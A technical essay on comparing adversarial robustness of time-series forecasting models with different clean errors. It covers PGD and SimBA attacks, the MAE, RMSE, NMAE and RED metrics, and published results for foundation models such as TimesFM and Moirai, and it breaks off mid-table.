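# Comparing adversarial robustness across models with different clean error

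## Clean error, attacked error and the problem of comparison

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep predicting well when someone deliberately alters its input to spoil or steer the prediction. Researchers first studied it in image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. They later studied it in regression models, which output numbers instead of labels. Forecasting models are regression models that predict future values of a quantity, such as electricity demand, road traffic or sales. Grid operators plan around forecasts of wind power. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) points out that the weather data behind these forecasts often come from public sources that hackers could corrupt.

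A forecaster's clean error is its error against the true values on unaltered inputs, and its attacked error is its error against the true values when an attacker has altered the input. The robustness of two forecasters is hard to compare because their clean errors usually differ. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six time-series foundation models, which are forecasting models pretrained on many domains and used on new series without further training. On weather data from Jena, Moirai had a clean error of 0.21 and TimesFM 0.05 (as a share of the size of the true values), so Moirai's error was about four times as large before any attack. If an attack then raises both errors, it is unclear which model it has harmed more, and common measures can rank the two in opposite orders.

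The same problem applies to newer models. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) evaluates newer releases, including TimesFM 3.0, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2, and their errors also differ. The 2025 attack figures are for the older releases.

### Forecasters and attacks

A forecasting model takes the most recent stretch of a series, $x$, and returns a prediction $\hat{y} = f(x)$ of the next $T$ values. An adversarial perturbation is a small sequence $\delta$ that an attacker adds to the input, so that the model receives $x + \delta$. The perturbation budget limits how much of the input the attacker may change and by how much. Heinrich and colleagues, for example, allowed wind speed to change by up to about half a metre per second. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In an untargeted attack, the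 attacker tries to make the prediction as wrong as possible, in any direction. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to move the prediction close to a chosen sequence, such as a steady rise in wind power that no weather model predicts.

Zhang and colleagues report their main results for one white-box and one black-box algorithm. The white-box algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed as the strongest gradient-based attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. At each step, the attacker computes how small changes to each input value affect the error, moves each value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the error, and brings the result back within the budget if it has exceeded it. A targeted attack instead moves each value in the direction that reduces the distance from the target.

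The black-box algorithm is the Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA), introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019). The attacker picks a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, adds a small step along it to the input, and checks whether the output has moved the right way. If not, the attacker subtracts the step instead. If that also fails, the attacker discards the direction and picks another.

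### Error metrics

For true values $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and predictions $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$, the mean absolute error (MAE), the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the normalised mean absolute error (NMAE) are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|$$

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}$$

$$\text{NMAE} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} |y_t|}$$

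If the true value is 20 at each of four time steps and a model misses by 1, 1, 1 and 9, its MAE is 3, its RMSE is about 4.6 and its NMAE is 0.15. The RMSE is higher than the MAE because squaring gives extra weight to the one large miss, which matters if an attack damages the forecast at only a few time steps.

NMAE has no units, so it allows comparison between series as different as births and server loads. In the clean results of Zhang and colleagues, it ranges from 0.02, for the two best models on daily to monthly births in the United States, to 1.44, for the worst model on a data set of sales figures. A value above 1 means that the errors add up to more than the quantity itself. On any one series, the denominator of NMAE comes from the data and is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect how the models rank. Dividing by a model's own clean error can change the ranking, because each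 model then has a different denominator.

The formulas also work with another sequence in place of the truth. The sequence used as the standard is called the reference. It may be the truth, the model's own clean forecast (its prediction from the unaltered input) or the attacker's target.

Some models output a distribution of possible values for each time step instead of a single number. The usual score for these is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the outcome. Lower is better. A forecast does well if it puts most of its probability close to the outcome, and badly if it concentrates its probability far from the outcome or spreads it too widely. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, CRPS is the absolute error.

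### Two models under one attack

Suppose that models A and B forecast the same series, and that an attacker with the same budget attacks both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 2 | 10 |
| Attacked error | 8 | 16 |
| Added error (attacked minus clean) | 6 | 6 |
| Ratio (attacked divided by clean) | 4 | 1.6 |

The attack adds the same amount of error to both models. A does much worse than B on the ratio of attacked to clean error, because its error quadruples. But A is much better on attacked error, and is more accurate under attack than B is without one.

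The tie in added error also depends on the metric. If the table's figures are RMSEs, someone else could report the same experiment as mean squared error (MSE), which is RMSE squared. A's error then rises from 4 to 64 and B's from 100 to 256. The added error is now 60 for A and 156 for B, so B seems to be more affected, even though the models and the attack are the same. The ratios of attacked to clean error grow to 16 for A and 2.56 for B.

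Published results for two forecasting models come close to this example. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasters on matched pairs of inputs, one clean and one with a simulated fault such as a failing sensor or a block of missing readings, and scored both forecasts against the same true future. The arithmetic is the same for faults as for attacks. N-BEATS had the lowest clean MSE of the 21, 0.449, against 1.072 for FEDformer. With faulty inputs, N-BEATS rose to 21.59 and FEDformer to 24.29, so the added errors were 21.14 and 23.22. N-BEATS had the lower error on both kinds of input and a slightly smaller added error, yet its ratio of faulty to clean error was 54.6 against FEDformer's 22.6. (The ratios are averages over six data sets, so 54.6 is not exactly 21.59 divided by 0.449.) Zhao and colleagues cite these two models as a warning that a very small clean error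 inflates the ratio, and for that reason they print the added error beside it.

The measures sometimes agree. Heinrich and colleagues attacked a recurrent network that forecasts power for single wind farms and a convolutional network that forecasts wind power for the whole of Germany. PGD raised the recurrent network's RMSE from 12.90% to 15.30% of installed capacity, and the convolutional network's from 5.24% to 46.18%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the convolutional network is worse by attacked error, added error and ratio. If the model with the lower clean error ends up with the higher attacked error, the attack must also have added more to its error and multiplied it by more. The ratio and the attacked error can therefore disagree, as they do for A and B, only when the model with the lower clean error also has the lower attacked error.

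### Three questions behind the numbers

Asking what the comparison is for removes much of the confusion. A user choosing a model to deploy wants to know how large its error will be under attack, and the attacked error measures that directly. This user should choose A and has little reason to care why A's error quadrupled, since B's error is 10 even without an attack.

Attacked error alone is a poor guide to how much damage an attack did, but researchers sometimes report only that. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as maintaining performance under attack relative to clean data, but its results tables for household power forecasts give only the RMSE under attack. Its headline figure, an error up to 2.42 times higher, is relative to a rival attack, not to clean input. The missing clean figure matters because the attacker strikes only when the model's prediction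 interval is unusually wide. *INTARG* treats a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but it ordinarily marks a moment that is hard to forecast, so some of the extra error may have been there without any attack.

A researcher studying sensitivity wants to know how much error the attack adds, separate from the weakness the model already had. The paired design of Zhao and colleagues serves this purpose. The added error can be expressed as a difference or as a proportion of the error before the attack. Zhang and colleagues chose the proportion, which they call Relative Error Deviation (RED). A and B tie on the difference, but their RED would be 3 and 0.6. A difference seems the better choice where each unit of error costs the same whichever model makes it, as with a megawatt-hour that somebody has to buy at short notice. A proportion suits a study of how much of its former accuracy a model loses.

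An operator watching for manipulation may instead worry about displacement, the distance between a model's attacked forecast and its clean forecast. Clean and attacked error do not determine displacement. Suppose the true value is 100 and B forecasts 110 from clean input, an error of 10. An attack that leaves B with an error of 16 may have moved the forecast to 116, a displacement of 6, or to 84, a displacement of 26. An attacker could also move the forecast from 110 to 90. The error would still be 10 and the added error zero, but an operator who was preparing for a surplus would now be preparing for a shortage. Anyone with a trusted copy of the input can also compute displacement before the true value is known.

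### No ready-made success count

Work on classifiers mostly avoids these difficulties because an attack either changes the label or does not, although the choice of attack is still open to argument. SimBA in its original form stops as soon as the correct class no longer has the highest probability, so Guo and colleagues could report a success rate. They computed it on 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, so that existing mistakes would not inflate the count. Mądry and colleagues report accuracy under attack of more than 89% for their best model on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs.

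Regression has no such event to count. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) attributes this to the lack of a natural margin, a boundary at which a prediction turns from right to wrong, and its attacks on regression models make the output change as much as possible. The filter that Guo and colleagues applied has no good counterpart in regression either. Almost every forecast of a continuous quantity is a little wrong even without an attack, so keeping only the perfect ones would leave almost none to test.

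*Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) points out that a regression model's output should change somewhat when its input does, so not every change in the output is a failure. A wind power model whose forecast stayed the same when the wind speed dropped would be broken, however stable it looked. In one example, Heinrich and colleagues had to raise the limit on perturbations to twenty times its normal size to bring their recurrent network's forecast close to a chosen target, and the altered wind speeds often took on the shape of the resulting power forecast. They read this as a sign that the model was behaving correctly.

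Choosing a threshold makes it possible to count successful attacks on a regression model, but the count then depends on the threshold. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) requires an attack to move the model's output by at least a chosen amount $\theta$, and *Adversarial Interaction Attack* (2021) describes an earlier attack, on models that read brain signals, with a similar minimum distance. Suppose that an attack on A or B succeeds if it raises the error from below a limit to above it. With a limit of 5, the attack succeeds only against A, because B's error was already above 5 before the attack. With a limit of 12, it succeeds only against B. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) uses no threshold, on the ground that regression has no formal definition of an adversarial attack, and reports the RMSE on perturbed test data, which is the attacked error.

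## Untargeted attacks: error against the truth or against the model's own forecast

With no boundary to push a forecast across, an untargeted attacker needs something to push it away from. The natural choice is the truth. Heinrich and colleagues write the attacker's problem for wind power forecasts as

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $y$ is the power the turbines actually generated, $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as the squared error, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The attacker can instead push the forecast away from the model's own clean forecast, $\hat{y} = f(x)$:

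$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

For a very accurate model, maximizing error against the truth is nearly the same problem as maximizing error against the model's own clean forecast, because that forecast lies close to the truth. The two problems differ more as clean error grows, so the choice between them matters when comparing models of unequal accuracy.

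### What the attacker knows

A researcher testing a model on historical data can solve either problem because the values to forecast are on file, but a real attacker has to act before those values exist. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, first write the objective with the truth, then replace it with the model's own prediction because using the truth would leak the future to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues use one formula in which the reference can be the truth, the clean forecast or a target. For untargeted attacks, they use the clean forecast for the same reason. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, define a similar attack on models that output a distribution. Their attacker picks some future time steps and maximises the squared distance between the mean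 forecasts from the altered and the original input.

The attack and the score can use different references. Researchers usually score the result against the truth, whatever they used to build the attack:

| | How the attacker moves the forecast | Reference for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and colleagues (untargeted) | Away from the truth | Truth |
| Zhang and colleagues (untargeted) | Away from the clean forecast | Truth |
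| Liu and colleagues | Towards random noise | Truth |
| Yoon and colleagues | Towards various targets, keeping the worst result | Truth |

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also score against the truth, but count only the time steps that the attacker altered, so that untouched steps don't dilute the result. In a second experiment, Yoon and colleagues append one false observation to the series, between a tenth of the true value and ten times it, and compare the new forecasts with the model's original forecasts for the same dates rather than with the truth.

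When the two references differ, the attacker is not maximising the quantity in the results table. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the clean forecast in place of the truth introduces a bias, and that scores are then not directly comparable between models with different clean errors. Part of their remedy is to divide the added error by the clean error, as RED does. Whether division can remove the bias depends on how the bias arises, which is easy to see in a linear model. Work on classifiers had already separated the two references, and one of them causes a practical problem for the attack algorithm.

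### Prediction change and error

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups definitions of a successful attack on a classifier by what they compare the prediction on the altered input with. Let $h$ be the classifier, $c$ the function that gives the true label, $x$ the original input and $x'$ the altered input.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
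| Prediction change | $h(x') \neq h(x)$ |
| Corrupted instance | $h(x') \neq c(x)$ |
| Error region | $h(x') \neq c(x')$ |

Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker with a given budget can succeed on a randomly drawn input. Diochnos and colleagues note that all three definitions extend to any loss function, so they apply to forecasting too. Measuring loss against the model's clean forecast corresponds to the prediction-change definition, and measuring it against the recorded truth corresponds to the corrupted-instance definition.

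When the attack budget is zero, prediction-change risk is zero for every model, because an unaltered input gives an unaltered prediction. Corrupted-instance risk at that budget equals the model's ordinary (clean) error rate. Diochnos and colleagues describe a stricter definition, due to Suggala and colleagues, which requires the attacked prediction to differ from both $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ and subtracts the ordinary risk, giving a classifier's version of added error.

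The prediction-change and error-region definitions coincide when the model is right on the original input and the small alteration doesn't change the true label. Both conditions are reasonable to assume for photographs that the classifier labelled correctly and that look the same to a person after the alteration. In regression, nearly every forecast has some error, so the first condition rarely holds.

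The definitions can give very different results for the same model. Diochnos and colleagues analyse a problem where the input is a string of ones and zeros, and the true label is "yes" only if every position in some fixed set holds a one. The model has learnt a rule of the same form, but its set may be wrong. Suppose the model's set has 20 positions and the true set has two. By their formulas, an attacker has to flip about ten positions on average to change the model's prediction, but at most three to make the model wrong. The model predicts "no" for nearly every input, and its prediction is hard to change, but an attacker can easily turn the input into one whose true label is "yes".

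For that reason Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error region as the default. It suits forecasting less well, because $c(x')$ would be the future that would have followed if the altered history had been real, which nobody observes. A hacker who falsifies a wind speed reading doesn't change the wind, so the grid operator still has to deal with the power that the real wind produces. The recorded truth therefore seems the right standard for measuring harm, but it is less fair for judging the model. A classifier that is correct everywhere has no error-region risk, yet can have a large risk under both of the other definitions. Similarly, a model that converts wind speed to power perfectly will give a wrong forecast from a false wind speed.

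### A flat start for gradient attacks

If the loss is the squared distance from the clean forecast, PGD has no gradient to follow at the start. Write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the forecast with respect to the inputs. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\delta \,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2 = 2\,J^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)$$

and at $\delta = 0$ the bracket is zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, the sign of zero is zero, and the search never leaves the original input. Switching to absolute error doesn't help, because its derivative is undefined at that point and software commonly returns zero there.

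Starting PGD from a random point within the budget, as Mądry and colleagues already proposed, solves the problem. Heinrich and colleagues left out the random start because it made no significant difference in their preliminary tests. They could do without it because their attack pushes the forecast away from the truth, so the bracket at the start is the model's own clean error, which is rarely zero.

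Zhang and colleagues' update rule doesn't specify the starting point. Their attack clearly moved the input, since PGD multiplied the error of TimesFM many times over. A random start would explain this, but so would a rounding difference. PGD discards the size of the gradient, so a difference in the last decimal place is enough to trigger a full-sized first step in a meaningless direction. Anyone who repeats such an attack needs to know the starting point and the number of restarts.

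SimBA uses no gradients but has a related weakness. When the clean forecast is the reference, the loss starts at zero, so any first step that changes the forecast increases the loss, and SimBA keeps whichever sign it tried first. Yoon and colleagues define their attack by distance from the clean mean forecast, but in practice they search towards targets that differ from the clean forecast, so the gradient at the start is generally not zero.

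In each case an arbitrary first step can decide which way the forecast goes. That would be harmless if all directions did equal damage.

### A linear forecaster worked through

The derivation in this part is original, except for the squared-error formula and its bounds, which *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) proved for linear regression.

Take a model that forecasts a single value as a weighted sum of its inputs, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and let the attacker change each input by at most $e$. To raise the forecast as far as possible, he raises every input with a positive weight by $e$ and lowers every input with a negative weight by $e$. The forecast then moves by

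$$s = e \sum_i |w_i|$$

With weights 3, −2 and 1 and a budget of 0.5 per input, $s$ is 3. Reversing every change shifts the forecast by −3, and smaller changes can produce any shift between −3 and 3. The residual $r = y - \hat{y}$ is the gap between the truth and the clean forecast, so $|r|$ is the clean error.

An attacker who knows the truth pushes the forecast away from it. The gap grows from $|r|$ to $|r| + s$. Averaged over many forecasts, the mean absolute error therefore rises by exactly $s$, whatever the clean error was. The squared error of a single forecast rises by

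$$(|r| + s)^2 - r^2 = 2s|r| + s^2$$

so the mean squared error rises by $2s\,\mathbb{E}|r| + s^2$, where $\mathbb{E}|r|$ is the clean MAE. A less accurate model suffers a larger rise in MSE from the same shift. Ribeiro and Schön obtain the same expression and cover other kinds of budget too, by replacing the sum of absolute weights with another measure of their size.

Now suppose that the attacker knows only the clean forecast. Moving it up by $s$ and moving it down by $s$ take it equally far from where it was, so he has no reason to prefer either. One direction leads away from the truth and leaves an error of $|r| + s$. The other leads towards the truth, and possibly past it, and leaves an error of $\big||r| - s\big|$. If he picks at random, the average error is

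$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|r| + s + \big||r| - s\big|\Big) = \max(|r|,\, s)$$

and the average rise is $\max(0,\, s - |r|)$.

In this example, the attacker can shift the forecasts of two models, C and D, equally far, with $s = 3$. C has a clean error of 1 on every forecast and D has a clean error of 4.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 1 | 4 |
| *Attack away from the truth* | | |
| Error after the attack | 4 | 7 |
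| Rise in MAE | 3 | 3 |
| Rise in MSE | 15 | 33 |
| *Attack away from the clean forecast* | | |
| Error after the attack | 4 or 2 | 7 or 1 |
| Average rise in MAE | 2 | 0 |
| Average rise in MSE | 9 | 9 |

The attack away from the clean forecast moves D's forecast by 3 every time, as far as it moves C's. D still looks immune on MAE because half of those moves raise its error from 4 to 7 and the other half lower it to 1, so the average stays at 4. C gains less from a move toward the truth because its forecast is already close, and a shift of 3 overshoots.

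What the attacker knows also determines which metric's rise depends on the clean error. When the attacker knows the truth, MAE rises equally for both models, but the rise in MSE depends on the clean error. When the attacker knows only the clean forecast, MSE rises by $s^2$ for both models, and the rise in MAE depends on the clean error. Someone could therefore run the same attack algorithm on both models and report, without any arithmetic error, that D was hit harder, that C was hit harder or that they tied.

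The average clean error isn't always enough to predict the result either. A model that is perfect on half of its forecasts and misses by 8 on the rest has a clean MAE of 4, like D. The attack away from the clean forecast adds 3 to the error of each perfect forecast and, on average, nothing to the error of the others, so this model's MAE rises by 1.5, while D's didn't rise.

### The value of knowing the truth

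The gap between the two attacks measures how much the attacker loses by not knowing the future. On MAE, it averages $\min(|r|, s)$, which is 1 against C and 3 against D. The gap is larger for D because its less accurate forecast gives the attacker a poorer estimate of the truth. This protects D somewhat, but only while the attacker has no better estimate.

An attacker often has some information about which side of the forecast the truth lies on. Suppose the attacker of D also has access to C. C's forecast is within 1 of the truth and D's is 4 away, so C's forecast lies on the same side of D's as the truth does. By pushing D's forecast away from C's, the attacker gets an error of 7 every time. A public weather or demand forecast could also reveal the harmful direction, as could knowing that D tends to forecast too low. If the attacker guesses that direction correctly three times out of four,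 D's MAE rises by 1.5 on average and C's by 2.5.

Under MSE, an attacker gains only a limited advantage from knowing the truth. The average squared error under the attack away from the clean forecast is $r^2 + s^2$. Ribeiro and Schön show that, averaged over the data, the error under the truth-based attack is between one and two times this quantity. For C, the error is 10 under the forecast-based attack and 16 under the truth-based attack, and for D it is 25 and 49. So an evaluator who scores a linear model by MSE and attacks away from the clean forecast understates the worst case by at most half.

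In practice the evaluator has the truth even if the attacker doesn't, and Yoon and colleagues sensibly use it only after the search. They search for perturbations towards several targets, discard those that exceed the budget, and keep the one with the largest error against the truth. Applied to C and D with one target above the clean forecast and one below, this procedure would find errors of 4 and 7, the same as the truth-based attack. The search itself uses no future values, but the choice of the worst result does, so the score still describes an attacker who happens to choose the most damaging target.

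Liu and colleagues argue for building attacks from the clean forecast because it is realistic, and that seems right for estimating what a particular attacker would achieve. It is a poor basis for ranking models, though, unless the score also accounts for pushes that happen to move the forecast closer to the truth. Dividing by clean error doesn't fix this, because D's average rise in MAE is zero and so the ratio is also zero.

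Published results contain small examples of lucky pushes. On births in the United States, Zhang and colleagues report a RED of −0.01 for the model UniTS under SimBA. The minus sign means that an attack intended to spoil the forecasts left them very slightly more accurate on average. (It also confirms that the score uses the truth as its reference, since no attack can bring a forecast closer to the clean forecast than it was at the start.)

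Liu and colleagues compared their attack with random noise of the same size, 2% of the mean of the data, on hourly readings from electricity transformers. One of their forecasters, LLMTime, writes the series as text and has a language model continue it. With LLaMa 2 as the language model, the noise lowered the MAE from 0.244 to 0.237, and with Mistral it lowered the MSE from 0.097 to 0.094. The other metric rose in each case, so the decreases may be due to chance. The attack raised both metrics for both models.

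### Where the linear case stops

C and D have the same $s$ by assumption. In real models sensitivity and clean error both vary, and a lower clean error doesn't imply a smaller shift. Ribeiro and Schön give an example with $m$ inputs, each weakly related to the outcome. The best predictor gives each input a weight of $1/\sqrt{m}$ and has a clean MSE of $1/m$, but its absolute weights add up to $\sqrt{m}$. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.01, then with 100 inputs the clean MSE is 0.01 and their bounds put the attacked MSE between 0.02 and 0.04. With 10,000 inputs the clean MSE falls to 0.0001, but the attacked MSE is at least 1, which is as large as the variance of the outcome. The more accurate model is therefore more fragile here, whether its error is measured against the truth or against its own forecast.

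A single forecast value is also an unusually easy case for the attacker. Most forecasters predict a whole sequence, and the attacker has to use one perturbation against all of it. Suppose a model predicts two time steps, and every perturbation moves both forecasts by the same amount, up to 3 in either direction. If both clean forecasts are too low by 4, an attacker who knows the truth lowers them by 3 and the MAE rises by 3, as before. If one is too low by 4 and the other too high by 4, any shift that worsens one improves the other by the same amount, so the MAE stays at 4. If the forecasts miss by 1 in opposite directions, a shift of 3 raises the MAE from 1 to 3.

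These rises of 0 and 2 match those for D and C under the attack away from the clean forecast, even though this attacker knows the truth. So the rule that MAE rises by $s$ regardless of clean error holds only if a single perturbation can push the forecast further from the truth at every time step. A uniform shift easily worsens a forecast whose overall level is wrong, but does less damage to one that gets the level right and misplaces the peaks. An attacker with finer control over individual time steps could still exploit the misplaced peaks. The sequences in the short-term tests of Zhang and colleagues run from 8 to 48 steps, long enough for a forecast to be too high at some steps and too low at others.

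In neural networks, $s$ changes from one input to the next and may differ between upward and downward shifts. Wind power can't fall below zero or exceed the installed capacity, so a sensible model that already forecasts close to capacity has almost no room to move up. If the truth is lower than that forecast, the attacker needs to raise the forecast to increase the error, which is the direction with almost no room. For a linear model, the attacker can calculate the best perturbation directly, but for a neural network, PGD and SimBA have to search for it and may miss it. The linear formulas therefore show that the choice of reference alone can change a ranking, but they don't estimate how often it does.

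### Bounding added error by displacement

One relation between the two references does hold for any model, linear or not. Let $\hat{y}'$ be the attacked forecast. The triangle inequality says that going from $\hat{y}'$ to $y$ by way of $\hat{y}$ is never shorter than going directly:

$$|\hat{y}' - y| \;\le\; |\hat{y}' - \hat{y}| + |\hat{y} - y|$$

If we subtract the clean error from both sides and average over all time steps, we find that the added MAE can't exceed the mean displacement. The same argument with the two forecasts exchanged shows that it can't fall below minus the mean displacement. The added MAE equals the mean displacement only if, at every step, the attack pushes the forecast directly away from the truth or leaves it unchanged.

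Taking the third side of the triangle gives an upper limit on the displacement itself, so that

$$\text{attacked error} - \text{clean error} \;\le\; \text{displacement} \;\le\; \text{attacked error} + \text{clean error}$$

The same holds for RMSE and NMAE, but not for MSE, because squared distances don't obey the triangle inequality. If the errors in the earlier table are MAEs, the displacement is between 6 and 10 for model A, whose error rose from 2 to 8, and between 6 and 26 for model B, whose error rose from 10 to 16. The width of the range is twice the clean error, so clean and attacked error give a much better estimate of how far the forecast moved when the model is accurate.

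This makes it possible to check whether some published comparisons depend on the choice of reference, without rerunning anything. The errors that Heinrich and colleagues report before and after PGD imply that their recurrent network's forecasts moved by between 2.4% and 28.2% of installed capacity, so they may have moved much more than the small rise in error suggests. The convolutional network's forecasts moved by at least 40.9%, so it is worse by displacement as well.

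Zhang and colleagues' results for Jena weather data are less uniform. Multiplying each RED by the clean error gives only an approximate added NMAE, because the published figures are rounded averages over many budgets.

| | TimesFM | Moirai |
|---|---|---|
| Clean NMAE | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Added NMAE under PGD | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| Possible displacement under PGD | 1.9 to 2.0 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| Added NMAE under SimBA | 0.11 | 0.03 |
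| Possible displacement under SimBA | 0.11 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.45 |

Under PGD, TimesFM's forecasts moved much further than Moirai's, however the errors are interpreted. SimBA also added more error to TimesFM, but the ranges of possible forecast movement overlap. Moirai's clean error is large enough that its forecasts could have moved more than twice as far as TimesFM's, with most of that movement cancelling out in the error measured against the truth.

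## Relative Error Deviation: dividing the added error by the clean error

The Relative Error Deviation (RED) of Zhang and colleagues divides the added error by the clean error, so the same added error counts for more when the clean error is small. For example, a rise of 0.1 in NMAE matters much more for a forecast of births that is off by 2% than for a sales forecast that is already off by 80%.

They designed it to deal with both the bias of treating the clean forecast as correct and the differences in clean error between models.

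### The formula

Let $y$ be the truth, $\hat{y}$ the clean forecast, $\hat{y}'$ the attacked forecast and $\mathcal{E}$ an error metric such as NMAE. For an untargeted attack,

$$\text{RED}_{\mathcal{E}} = \frac{\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}', y) - \mathcal{E}(\hat{y}, y)}{\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}, y) + \kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero if the clean forecast happens to be perfect. (For targeted attacks, a different version of the formula measures how much closer the forecast has come to the attacker's target.)

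A RED of 0 means the attack left the error unchanged, 1 means the error doubled, and 3 means it quadrupled. RED has no upper limit, and its lowest possible value is about −1, which occurs when the attack makes the forecast perfect. Ignoring $\kappa$, RED is the ratio of attacked to clean error, minus one, so it ranks models in the same order as that ratio.

Any factor that multiplies both errors cancels, so a forecast has the same RED in kilowatts as in megawatts. On a single series, MAE and NMAE also give the same RED, because NMAE is MAE divided by the average size of the true values. Squaring both errors changes RED, so model A's RED is 3 when computed from RMSE but 15 when computed from MSE. A published RED is therefore hard to interpret unless the error metric is named. Zhang and colleagues mainly use NMAE.

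The constant $\kappa$ doesn't help when the clean error is tiny but not zero. If a model has a clean error of 0.001 and an attack adds 0.05, RED is 50 for any $\kappa$ small enough not to affect ordinary results.

### The reference in the pseudocode

The formula requires the ground truth, but Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't supply it. For an untargeted attack, the pseudocode sets $y$ to the clean forecast, uses $y$ to search for a perturbation, and then uses it again to compute RED. If the pseudocode is followed literally, the clean error would be the distance between the clean forecast and itself, which is zero. The denominator would then contain only $\kappa$, so RED would be the displacement divided by $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ were 0.00000001, a displacement of 0.05 would give a RED of five million.

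The published values run from −0.01 to 48.79, and the negative one, as noted earlier, is impossible if the clean forecast is the reference. Zhang and colleagues also report that their strongest attack raises errors to as much as 50 times the clean level. If both errors are distances from the truth, this matches the RED of 48.79, which corresponds to a ratio of 49.79. So almost certainly they scored against the truth and the pseudocode reuses a variable name by mistake. Reimplementing the procedure requires two references, the clean forecast for the search and the truth for the score.

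RED avoids treating the clean forecast as correct because it scores forecasts against the true values, not because it divides by the clean error. Plain added error, scored the same way, would avoid the problem equally well.

### Six models on eight data sets

Zhang and colleagues took eight data sets from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark for forecasting models. They used the released models without further training and gave each one the last 128 values of a series as input. The attack budget set the share $r$ of those values that the attacker could change and a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of each change. Both $r$ and $\epsilon$ took the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the published REDs are averages over all 16 combinations.

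PGD ran for 300 steps of size 0.05 against four of the six models. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert the input values into discrete categories, which makes standard gradient attacks impractical. The main results for these two models therefore come from SimBA alone.

Before any attack, the models had these errors (NMAE):

| Data set | TimesFM | TimeMoE | UniTS | Moirai | Chronos | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
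| Seattle traffic | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Cloud monitoring | 0.91 | 1.22 | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Electricity | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Transformers | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Sales | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 0.75 | 1.44 |
| Jena weather | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Solar power | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
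| US births | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

TimesFM has the lowest error, or ties for it, on five of the eight data sets, while TabPFN-TS has the highest on seven. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model underlying TabPFN-TS wasn't originally trained to forecast time series.

Under PGD, the REDs were:

| Data set | TimesFM | TimeMoE | UniTS | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic | 27.45 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.61 |
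| Cloud monitoring | 14.59 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Electricity | 27.25 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Transformers | 32.45 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 1.63 |
| Sales | 45.28 | 0.08 | 1.46 | 1.16 |
| Jena weather | 38.32 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Solar power | 48.79 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 1.05 |
| US births | 30.28 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

Under PGD, TimesFM's errors grew to between 16 and 50 times their clean level, while none of the other three models' errors reached three times theirs. TimesFM's low clean errors explain only a small part of this difference. Its estimated attacked error (the clean error multiplied by one plus RED) is also more than five times the next highest on every data set.

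SimBA produced much smaller values:

| Data set | TimesFM | TimeMoE | UniTS | Moirai | Chronos | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Cloud monitoring | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Electricity | 1.45 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Transformers | 1.66 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Sales | 3.99 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 2.17 |
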